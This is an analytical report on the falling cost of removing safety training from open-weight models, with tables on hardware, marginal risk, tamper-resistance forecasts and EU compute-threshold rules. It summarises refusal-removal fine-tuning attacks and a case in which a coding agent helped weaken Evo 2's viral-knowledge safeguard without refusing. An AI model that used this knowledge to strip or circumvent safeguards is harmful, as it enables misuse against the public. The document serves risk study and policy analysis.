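Open weights are free, but a misuser who relies on them has to accept a less capable model than the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models lag 6 to 12 months behind.

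That lag can matter greatly for a difficult task. Adam Hadley's article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal, cites a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's successor to the K2 models. On a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, so removing its safety training would not enable it to complete the remaining steps.

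### Hardware to run it

A model has to fit in memory before anyone can use it. The minimum is

memory in gigabytes = (billions of weights) × (bits per weight) / 8.

The text being processed takes up some more memory. The table applies the formula to models of several sizes. It also lists the cost of renting enough 80-gigabyte GPUs to hold the 4-bit version, at the two hourly prices used earlier, $1.50 and $3.33.

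| Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 8 bits | GPUs at 4 bits | Rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 8 GB | 1 | $1.50–3.33 |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 70 GB | 1 | $1.50–3.33 |
| 405 billion | 203 GB | 405 GB | 3 | $4.50–10 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1,000 GB | 7 | $10.50–23 |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | 18 | $27–60 |

An 8B model doesn't need a rented GPU, since many laptops can hold it. Sokhansanj found that more than half of the altered models came in a file format designed for consumer hardware. The format lets a computer use its ordinary memory when its graphics card is too small, though the model runs more slowly.

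For larger models, running costs soon exceed the cost of removal. Volkov altered the 70B model in 45 minutes. Anyone who then rents the same GPU to run the model for longer than that spends more on running it than on altering it, whatever the hourly price. A month of continuous use would cost between $1,080 and $2,400.

Hadley considers a model with 2.8 trillion weights out of reach for an individual with home hardware. He calls this a logistics barrier because it disappears once somebody hosts an altered version and lets others use it over the internet. Such hosting was rare in October 2025. Sokhansanj found one altered model among 529 on a large service that resells access to models. But 10a Labs has since described a company that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it.

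Use of altered models seems to have grown more in step with how easy they were to run than with how easy it was to remove safety training. 10a Labs also counted public software projects built around altered models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, when compressed models had become easy to install. The supply of altered models jumped only after an automated removal tool appeared in November 2025, when the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The timing doesn't prove what caused the growth in projects, but the tool made removal easier too late to have started it.

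### Skill

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, may reduce the skill an actor needs. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes the best-documented example, a March 2026 case study published by the research organisation GovAI. It involved Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, so the safeguard was the model's lack of knowledge, as with the pretraining filters discussed earlier.

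Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, weakened this safeguard in one weekend using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work cost about $760 in GPU time and agent fees, and the agent never refused. Black, an expert, had taken several weeks to get a similar result in an earlier study.

The team measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a sequence, so lower is better. For viruses in the new training data, the median fell from 3.61 to 2.44. For viruses held back for testing, which better show what the model had learned in general, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09. The second improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). If the training had no effect on unseen viruses, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in ten.

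The weekend is also a poor measure of what a complete beginner would need. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer, and she could use training code that another team had published after Black's study. No comparison group worked without the agent. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge all this but are confident that the agent made the task considerably easier. They rate the danger from the altered model as low because other public models already do better at the same predictions.

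Skill was probably a small barrier to removing refusals even before such agents. In 2023 Chan and colleagues expected writing fine-tuning code to be a relatively insignificant difficulty, given the many tutorials and free software packages. The automated tool of November 2025 lowered the barrier further, and the number of people or groups publishing altered models rose from about 640 to more than 1,055 within five months.

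Using the model's answers takes a different kind of skill. Chan and colleagues note that some practical knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and seldom write it down. A language model trained on text may therefore lack it.

### Data, materials and labour

Specialist data can cost far more than the computation that uses it. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and would cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion to build, 12,000 times the $1 million training cost.

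An actor doesn't pay that cost, however, because the database is free to use. Data is a barrier only if it doesn't exist yet or its owners keep it private. Righetti and colleagues therefore favour restricting access to new datasets on dangerous viruses. They think data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful biological models, though they are unsure. Data is hardly a barrier to removing refusals, since 10 to 100 examples were enough in the 2023 studies.

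The costs of materials and labour are the hardest to estimate, and none of these studies estimates them. They also vary most from one harm to another. A fraudulent email requires neither materials nor labour. The same is true of AI-generated sexual images of children, which an offender can make with little more than a model and a computer. This misuse is already widespread, and Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for it.

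At the other extreme, a chemical or biological attack requires much besides a model. Chan and colleagues cite Michael Montague's argument that the bottleneck in biological risk is testing whether an agent can spread, which seems to be orders of magnitude harder than making it. They also mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose failed attacks show that small mistakes in method can defeat a motivated group. A model could help a group avoid such mistakes, but it can't do the laboratory work or obtain the supplies. Righetti and colleagues want governments to require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, because a coding agent can't easily get around a check on a physical product.

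### Does cheaper fine-tuning lead to more misuse?

Chan and colleagues argue that it does. They consider a class of actors who already want to cause harm, such as small groups interested in chemical weapons. Each actor has a benefit from an attack and a cost of carrying it out, and attacks only if

benefit − cost > 0.

The benefit of an attack depends on the actor's motives, so cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change it. In the simplest case, a lower cost raises every actor's net benefit by the same amount, and it becomes positive for those who were just below zero. Some of them may still not attack, but the argument only requires that more actors do on balance.

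Defenders can fine-tune models too. States might use them to monitor groups or find those responsible for attacks, which would make attacking riskier. Chan and colleagues judge this effect to be smaller than the benefit to attackers. They think investigators usually lack sensors in the right places rather than the means to process information, and that jurisdiction is the main obstacle when an attack crosses borders. They accept that better defences could reduce the total damage even if attacks became more frequent, for instance if models helped programmers find and repair security flaws before attackers exploited them.

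The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but its size depends on how large the saving is relative to the total cost of the misuse. Between 2023 and 2024, the published cost of removing a 70B model's refusals fell from under $200 to under $2.50, a saving of less than $200. That could be nearly two-thirds of the budget for a fraud that costs $300 to set up. For a $50,000 project it is at most 0.4%, and few actors can have been so close to their spending limit that this made the project affordable. Someone who downloads an already altered model saves nothing, because removal was free for them in both years.

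The help a model gives once it no longer refuses could have a larger effect. Chan and colleagues point out that a group looking for a human expert risks discovery by the police, and that using a model on a private computer avoids this risk. If the model can replace the expert, the group might save many times $200. Chan and colleagues thought the models of 2023 were not yet useful for their chemical example, but expected the argument to apply more to later models. The number of actors who cross the threshold therefore depends more on what the model can do for them than on the price of removal.

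### What does the model add to existing tools?

In their 2024 work on open models, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for focusing on marginal risk, the additional risk compared with what people could already do using closed models, search engines and other existing technology. If a search engine gives the same answer, an altered model adds little risk, however readily it complies.

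Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, tried to measure the difference. It sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, ran equivalent web searches with an AI agent, and graded what the models added. About a third of the nearly 2,500 replies gave real assistance beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one reply that went beyond public information. A model needed just one such reply to be counted, and the pilot covered only 26 of 152 planned types of misuse. Still, the results are evidence against the view that models only repeat what a search would find.

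But 25 of the 27 models still had their safety training, so the pilot suggests that people can get some harmful help without removing it. Compliance was 17% when the request stated a harmful purpose and 42% when it claimed to be for research. The two altered models in the sample complied with 89% and 100% of requests. For someone willing to lie about their purpose, removal therefore raises compliance from roughly 42% to those levels, which is a substantial gain but smaller than it would be if models with safety training always refused.

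Hadley answers another sceptical argument, that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt. He agrees that they do but says an altered model on a private computer has all these qualities and leaves no record with a provider. His organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. That count covers AI tools of every kind, so it doesn't show how often removing safety training made a difference.

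### Testing the two positions

Dombrowski and colleagues built a measure that combines what a model knows with its willingness to use it:

effective dangerous capability = (accuracy on a knowledge test) × (compliance with dangerous requests).

The safety gap is the difference in this measure before and after removal. In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. The table multiplies these scores by the compliance limits reported earlier, 5% before removal and 95% after, so its results are rough upper estimates.

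| | 1 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Measure before removal | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Measure after removal | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| After removal, corrected for guessing | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The last row adjusts their measure for guessing. The knowledge test offers four choices, so a model that knows nothing gets 25% right. Of the 75 percentage points above that level, the small model earns 40% and the large one 80%. The large model's adjusted score is therefore twice the small model's, compared with about one and a half times on the original measure.

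These results favour Chan and colleagues in one respect. Removal costs little at every model size but unlocks more in larger models, so the same few dollars buy more as open-weight models improve. The measure doesn't show how many people would misuse the model, and it is only a proxy for capability, because it multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by compliance with harmful ones. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that it will be too high if models are worse at answering the harmful ones. Their published accounts also differ on where the harmful questions came from. According to the paper, a language model wrote them from a list of topics, but according to *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), the team's own summary, they were reworded from the knowledge test.

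The safety gap compares an altered model with its own unaltered version, so it is also not the marginal risk in Kapoor's sense. Suppose an altered model scoring 0.76 is already public and a new model would score 0.78 without its refusals. The new model's safety gap is about 0.74, but releasing it adds only 0.02 to what is already available.

OpenAI made both comparisons when it tested gpt-oss for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a well-equipped attacker could achieve. On a test of written answers about biological threats, the safety gap was large: the released model scored zero because it refused, while the altered one scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The marginal risk on this test was close to zero, because three open-weight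 models that were already public had scores within the margin of error of the altered model's once the testers had got around their refusals.

Across the biology tests, the altered gpt-oss matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models. In OpenAI's own tests, it generally scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was also worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison with them probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

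In cybersecurity, removal made no difference, because the original gpt-oss never refused the test tasks. Extra training changed the scores by less than the margin of error, and every model failed all five simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. The models lacked the ability, though repeated attempts can partly make up for that. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

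In its tests, OpenAI assumed an attacker who had a computing budget of at least $1 million, advanced training software and the ability to collect specialist data. It says a beginner probably could not have assembled some of the datasets. The budget is at least 2,000 times the $500 reported for removing Kimi K2.5's refusals, so the attacker would spend nearly all of it on adding ability. The tests are also a counterexample to Hadley's remark that he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published an attempt to remove its own safeguards.

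The reassuring result applies to one model in August 2025, and OpenAI had an interest in releasing it. The company cautions against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases can add up to a large one. If ten releases each raised the best available score by three points, a developer could truthfully call each increase marginal, even though the score would have risen by 30 points in total.

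## How should the trend enter a forecast of misuse cost?

For most harms, a forecast should treat the removal of safety training as a small cost that has little further to fall. By July 2024, removing a small model's refusals cost less than 50 cents, so predicting the next fall accurately would barely change an estimate of what misuse costs. If developers can make removal expensive again by building tamper-resistant models, the forecast for those models depends heavily on how fast that cost then declines.

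### Why the line can't be extended

A 2,700-fold fall over two years is √2,700 ≈ 52 times a year. Volkov's run took five minutes, or 300 seconds, in July 2024. Two more years at the same rate would give

300 / 52² ≈ 0.1 seconds

in July 2026. Just copying the model's 16 GB of weights onto an A100 takes longer than that, because the connection carries at most 64 GB per second. Even at its peak speed, the chip could train the model on only about 1,000 tokens in a tenth of a second, or ten short question-and-answer pairs.

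The rate also depends on the starting point. The time fell from Yang and colleagues' one hour in October 2023 to five minutes in July 2024, a 12-fold fall in nine months, or a factor of 12^(12/9) ≈ 27 per year. The table gives the annual rate for the other starting points from earlier sections. The row for 70B models ends with Volkov's 45 minutes, and the other rows end with his 8B run.

| Starting point | Fall | Months | Yearly rate | Run time in July 2026 at that rate |
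|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca scaled up, dated 2022 as in Volkov | 2,700 | 24 | 52 | 0.1 seconds |
| Alpaca scaled up, with its true date of March 2023 | 2,700 | 16 | 375 | 0.002 seconds |
| Gade and colleagues, 20–90 GPU-hours | 240–1,080 | 9 | 1,500–11,000 | Under 0.0002 seconds |
| Lermen and colleagues, 70B, at most 133 GPU-hours | Up to 177 | 9 | Up to 1,000 | 0.003 seconds or more |
| Yang and colleagues, at most 1 GPU-hour | Up to 12 | 9 | Up to 27 | 0.4 seconds or more |
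| Yang and colleagues, 7B, estimated in FLOP | None | 9 | None | No fall |

The rates range from no fall to an 11,000-fold fall per year, so a forecaster could find a row to support almost any prediction. Part of the spread comes from the short intervals, because converting a nine-month change into a yearly rate magnifies any error in the starting figure, and several of these figures are only upper bounds. The FLOP row is the least affected by chips and software. It shows no fall, but it depends on an estimate of how much text Yang and colleagues used.

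A forecaster also has to decide whether to track the misuse cost for the best open-weight model of the day or for a fixed level of ability. The first can rise as models grow, even while the second falls.

### The prediction for 2025

Volkov concluded that "another 2-10× reduction in safety removal costs should be possible in 2025", far less than the 52-fold reduction that extending his own trend line would give. For the 8B model, his estimate would mean a run of between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes.

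It isn't clear how much of this reduction was still to come. Volkov based the prediction on the newer methods he had tried, and the one-minute time in his abstract is already a fivefold reduction from five minutes. None of the later studies in this report timed a comparable run, so the prediction remains untested. Dombrowski and colleagues used only 51 training examples, about a hundredth of Volkov's smaller set, which suggests that a large reduction was possible. But their fine-tuned models wrote noticeably worse answers, so their run is not directly comparable with Volkov's, which damaged the model less.

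For misuse, the outcome hardly matters. A tenfold reduction on a 50-cent run saves 45 cents.

### Misuse cost as a sum

A simple model makes the point general:

misuse cost = removal + running the model + skill + data + materials and labour,

where

removal = the lower of (cost of altering the model oneself) and (cost of finding and downloading an altered copy).

Suppose the cost of removing safety training falls from $200 to $2 while everything else stays the same. The table shows the effect on a project that cost $1,000 in total and on one that cost $100,000. It also shows the effect of a second hundredfold fall.

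| Removal cost | Total for the smaller project | Total for the larger project |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| $2 | $802 | $99,802 |
| $0.02 | $800.02 | $99,800.02 |

The first fall cuts the smaller total by about 20% and the larger by 0.2%. The second fall cuts them by 0.25% and 0.002%, respectively. The two falls look identical on a logarithmic chart of removal costs, so such a chart is a poor guide to misuse costs.

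Other costs are falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the smaller project spent $500 of its budget on running a model, a year's decline at that rate would save $400–450, more than twice the $198 saved on removal. The project might keep its budget the same and spend the savings on a better model or more output. But a forecast that included the falling cost of removal and held other costs constant would miss the larger drop in cost.

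Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated the hardware that misuse requires. Puri took historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, broke each into pieces of text, sound and images, and measured the computation needed to generate them with models of under 30 billion weights. Ten V100s, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, provided more computation than the upper estimate for every campaign. Ten second-hand V100s cost thousands of dollars. If an actor paid $3,000 for them, removing a model's safety training for $2 would add less than 0.1% to that cost.

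The cost of this hardware is also falling. Across more than 5,000 open-weight models, Puri found that the model size needed to reach one benchmark score had dropped about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such small models can carry out these campaigns, and that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful.

### A forecast for tamper-resistant models

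Removal would become a large part of the sum if a safeguard cost thousands of dollars to break. One forecaster, writing online in 2026, worked out how expensive it would have to be to keep biological misuse out of reach. The calculation starts from the actor's budget and works backwards:

breaking cost needed today = budget × (yearly rate of decline)^years.

The forecaster used two rates. Cheaper hardware alone reduces the cost of a given computation by 1.4 times a year. If better algorithms also reduce the computation needed by 3 times a year, the combined rate is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. To stay above a $10,000 budget for three years, a safeguard must therefore cost

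$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000 or $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000

to break today. The forecaster's reference point was the heaviest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, priced at about $200. Resistance would have to improve about 140-fold at the slower rate and 3,700-fold at the faster one.

Larger models might supply some of that resistance, because each training step on them takes more computation. The forecaster described this with a power law:

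C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ.

Here C₀ is the cost of breaking the safeguard on a model with N₀ weights (7 billion), and C is the cost for a model with N weights. The exponent *k* sets how quickly the cost grows with model size. If *k* is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to break, and if *k* is 2, it costs a hundred times as much. The next table gives the value of *k* that would keep the cost above $10,000 for three years.

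| Model size | Breaking cost at 7 billion weights | *k* needed at 1.4 times a year | *k* needed at 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 70 billion | $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 700 billion | $200 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 700 billion | $1,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 700 billion | $10,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The forecaster knew of no measurement of *k* for any safeguard. A plausible starting value is 1, because the compute needed to train on a fixed amount of text is proportional to the number of weights. The true value could be lower if, as the forecaster suspects, larger models need less text to relearn a subject.

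If *k* is 1, a safeguard that costs $200 to break on a model with 7 billion weights would cost about $29,000 to break on one with a trillion. At the slower rate of decline, the cost would still be just above $10,000 after three years. At the faster rate, it would drop below $10,000 in about nine months.

No safeguard can be worth more than the cost of replacing the model. Once training an equivalent from scratch is cheaper than breaking the safeguard, an actor will do that instead. The forecaster illustrated this ceiling with Evo 2, the DNA model that Lukosiute altered in a weekend, putting its training cost at about $10 million. At 4.2 times a year, this cost would supposedly fall below $100,000 in about four years and below $10,000 in about six. The formula gives earlier dates:

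- ln(100) / ln(4.2) ≈ 3.2 years to reach $100,000
- ln(1,000) / ln(4.2) ≈ 4.8 years to reach $10,000.

Rounding up to whole years would explain the figure of four years but not the figure of six. With cheaper hardware alone, the first step takes 13.7 years, which agrees with the forecaster's "over a decade".

Even these dates may be too late. The forecaster notes that an actor who wants one dangerous ability doesn't need everything else the original model learned, so a narrower and cheaper training run might be enough. The actor may not need to train anything if a better public model already exists, as with the altered Evo 2, and the ceiling on cost is then close to zero.

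### Do pretraining rates apply to fine-tuning?

The threefold figure for algorithms comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by the research organisation Epoch AI. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

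Hardware estimates have changed less. Epoch AI now finds that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. This estimate uses purchase prices, but someone altering a single model will usually rent hardware. The growth was also uneven, at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, so better value in new chips explains almost none of the fall in removal costs over that period.

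The table repeats the forecaster's two calculations with these rates.

| Assumption | Yearly rate | Breaking cost needed today | $10 million model below $100,000 | Below $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, hardware only | 1.4 | $27,000 | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
| Forecaster, combined | 4.2 | $741,000 | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| Newer hardware rate only | 1.49 | $33,000 | 11.5 years | 17.3 years |
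| Newer hardware rate, software at 2 | 2.98 | $265,000 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Newer hardware rate, software at 10 | 14.9 | $33 million | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Newer hardware rate, software at 50 | 74.5 | $4.1 billion | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

At Ho's best guess, a safeguard on Evo 2 would have to cost $33 million to break today to meet the three-year target. That is over three times what the model cost to train, so no safeguard could meet the target, because retraining would already be cheaper. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies even earlier dates, because it estimates that the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of ability halves every two months.

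These software rates measure how much less computation it takes to train a new model to a given level, so they suit the retraining ceiling much better than the breaking cost. Someone who fine-tunes a released model works with its original architecture and weights, which later advances in pretraining don't change. The breaking cost may still fall if chips get cheaper, training software gets faster, or someone finds a better attack or a smaller set of examples, but there is no reason to expect these changes to add up to the pretraining rate.

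Ho's essay contains two further reasons for doubt. First, the estimates don't fully capture gains in post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning, because companies publish too little about it. His table lists Anthropic's estimate of 3 times a year for that stage, but the company gave no reasoning for it. Second, much of the measured progress may appear only in very large runs. In one study Ho discusses, a modern architecture needed 26 times less computation than an older one at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is about the size of a removal run. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, well beyond the experiments, the factor exceeded 20,000. Both figures are for training from scratch, but they suggest that rates measured on the largest models would overstate progress in small jobs.

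*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between about 3 and 4 times a year: Epoch's, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and one from *The Price of Progress* based on the price of running models. Their agreement does not establish how fast the cost of misuse will fall, because none of them concerns undoing a safeguard.

The forecaster's 4.2 therefore mixes the cost of breaking one particular model with the cost of obtaining a given ability. The cost of breaking a particular model should fall at about the hardware rate of 1.49 times a year, apart from occasional improvements in method. At that rate, $200 becomes $60 after three years, compared with $2.70 at 4.2. The cost of obtaining a given ability can fall much faster, because newer and smaller models reach the same level. If the necessary model shrinks tenfold in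 a year, as in Puri's data, fine-tuning it on the same text takes a tenth of the computation. But the smaller model is a new release with its own safeguards, or with none, so its developer's choices matter as much as the trend.

### What a forecaster can do instead

A forecast should use the lowest credible cost, because actors can choose the cheapest method that works. For October 2023, the published costs for open-weight models include two of under $200 and one of at most a GPU-hour, or about $1.50. Their average, $134, is more than an actor needed to spend. A cost is credible if the altered model kept its abilities and the tests were sound. It should also come from a model large enough for the harm in question, so Yang and colleagues' GPU-hour on a 13B model doesn't establish the cost for a 70B model.

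Estimates would improve if researchers reported costs more fully. *The Price of Progress* recommends that evaluators publish the cost of their benchmark runs. Researchers who study the removal of safety training could likewise report the chip they used, the hours it ran, the number of tokens and the failed attempts.

The compute needed to remove safety training drops when someone finds a new method or publishes a file, and then may not change for years, so a smooth yearly rate describes it poorly. Progress in pretraining is also uneven, and Epoch AI credits a single architecture, the transformer, with almost two years' worth of it. For removal, the most important drop comes when somebody uploads an altered copy of a model, because everyone else can then skip the removal and the compute they need for it falls to roughly zero.

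A forecast of misuse cost needs the probability that someone will break a safeguard and publish the result, as well as the price of breaking it. An actor with a $10,000 budget may be unable to break a safeguard that costs $741,000 to remove, but can use the unsafeguarded model if a richer group shares it. If the chance of such a release is *p* each year, the chance that the safeguard lasts three years is (1 − *p*)³. At 50% a year, that is 12.5%. For at least even odds of lasting three years, the yearly chance must be no more than about 21%. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that a developer can't recall weights after releasing them, so the safeguard has to last for as long as the model remains useful to someone.

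Once the compute needed for removal drops below a certain level, further drops don't matter, because finding, downloading and loading the model file takes longer than the fastest removal runs. A forecast of refusal removal can therefore hold the cost at about a dollar for small models and let it vary only for models too large for one GPU.

The cost of restoring missing knowledge needs its own forecast. The $200 in the online forecast covers only the computation for an attack that failed, so it doesn't show what a successful attack would cost. If the training material costs tens of thousands of dollars, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest it might, the cost for a filtered model may already exceed the $10,000 line for anyone who has to assemble the data. Cheaper chips won't lower the cost of the data, but publishing a suitable dataset would eliminate it.

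The last step is to estimate how many actors each price excludes. Published work seldom does this. Puri simulates what campaigns need but includes no cost for removing safeguards. Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning brings in more attackers but don't estimate how many. The online forecast does include a cost for removing the safeguard, but compares it with only one budget. Its author concedes that another $10,000 may not deter a group that can pay for laboratory work.

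To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people or groups want to cause a harm, and their budgets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $1 million, so 250 fall in each tenfold range. The table shows how many could afford to cause the harm at three different costs of removing safety training.

| Removal cost | Other costs of $800 | Other costs of $99,800 |
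|---|---|---|
| $200 | 750 | 250 |
| $2 | 774 | 250 |
| $10,000 | 492 | 240 |

The fall from $200 to $2 adds 24 actors in the cheap case and almost none in the expensive one. Raising the cost of removal to $10,000 would exclude over a third of the actors from the cheap harm but only 4% from the expensive one. Real budgets won't follow this pattern, so a forecaster would need evidence about them. But the example shows that a costly safeguard excludes the most people from cheap harms such as fraud. Those harms depend on the model's willingness to help, which no tested defence prevents well. Filtering instead restricts specialised knowledge, which matters most for harms that are already expensive.

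### Rules based on compute

Some laws use computation to determine which models and modifications they cover. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives an indicative test, under which the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

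If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The table compares these thresholds with the estimate of about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for Volkov's 8B run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Threshold | FLOP | Multiple of the removal run |
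|---|---|---|
| A third of Llama 3 8B's training | 2.4 × 10²³ | 5 million |
| Fixed threshold, other general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10²² | 670,000 |
| Fixed threshold, models with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 67 million |

The last multiple overstates the gap, because a model with systemic risk would normally have far more than 8 billion weights and need more computation to alter. The comparison with the model's own training is fairer, and it barely depends on size, since a larger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to alter. Someone fully fine-tuning Llama 3 would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. Even the attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 1/600 of the computation needed to qualify.

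The European Commission justifies the threshold by its expectation that so much extra training will change a model significantly. That expectation is reasonable, but less training might also change a model significantly. The underlying standard is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing the refusals of a very capable model might well change its systemic risk significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* nevertheless describes the one-third rule as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

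Revising the Act's training-compute thresholds wouldn't close the gap, because a threshold low enough to catch a removal run would also catch a great deal of harmless work. By the earlier estimate, the original Alpaca training used about 12 times as much computation as Volkov's run. Puri found the same problem with limits on using models, because ordinary business and research workloads needed more computation than any of the simulated campaigns. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the thresholds. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update of the 10²⁵ figure but the Commission had not committed to one.

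Two proposals are based on the effects of a modification as well as its size. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases a risk. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing either the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Computation would serve as a proxy that is easier to measure.

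A model whose refusals have been removed can have nearly the same capability profile as the original, because successful removal leaves general ability intact, so a comparison of profiles could miss the change. Comparing individual answers would reveal it at once, but only if the questions included harmful requests.

Any such rule covers only some of the people who alter models. The provider obligations apply to those who place a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, so they don't cover a person who removes refusals on a private computer and keeps the result. The original developer is easier to regulate, and according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can enforce provider obligations with fines from 2 August 2026.

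A developer assessing the systemic risk of an open-weight model should assume that removing its refusals will cost users nothing. This modification is easy to foresee because it takes minutes, and strangers have published it within weeks of earlier releases. The European Commission argues that a developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications will change systemic risk, but its argument is about modifications above the one-third threshold.
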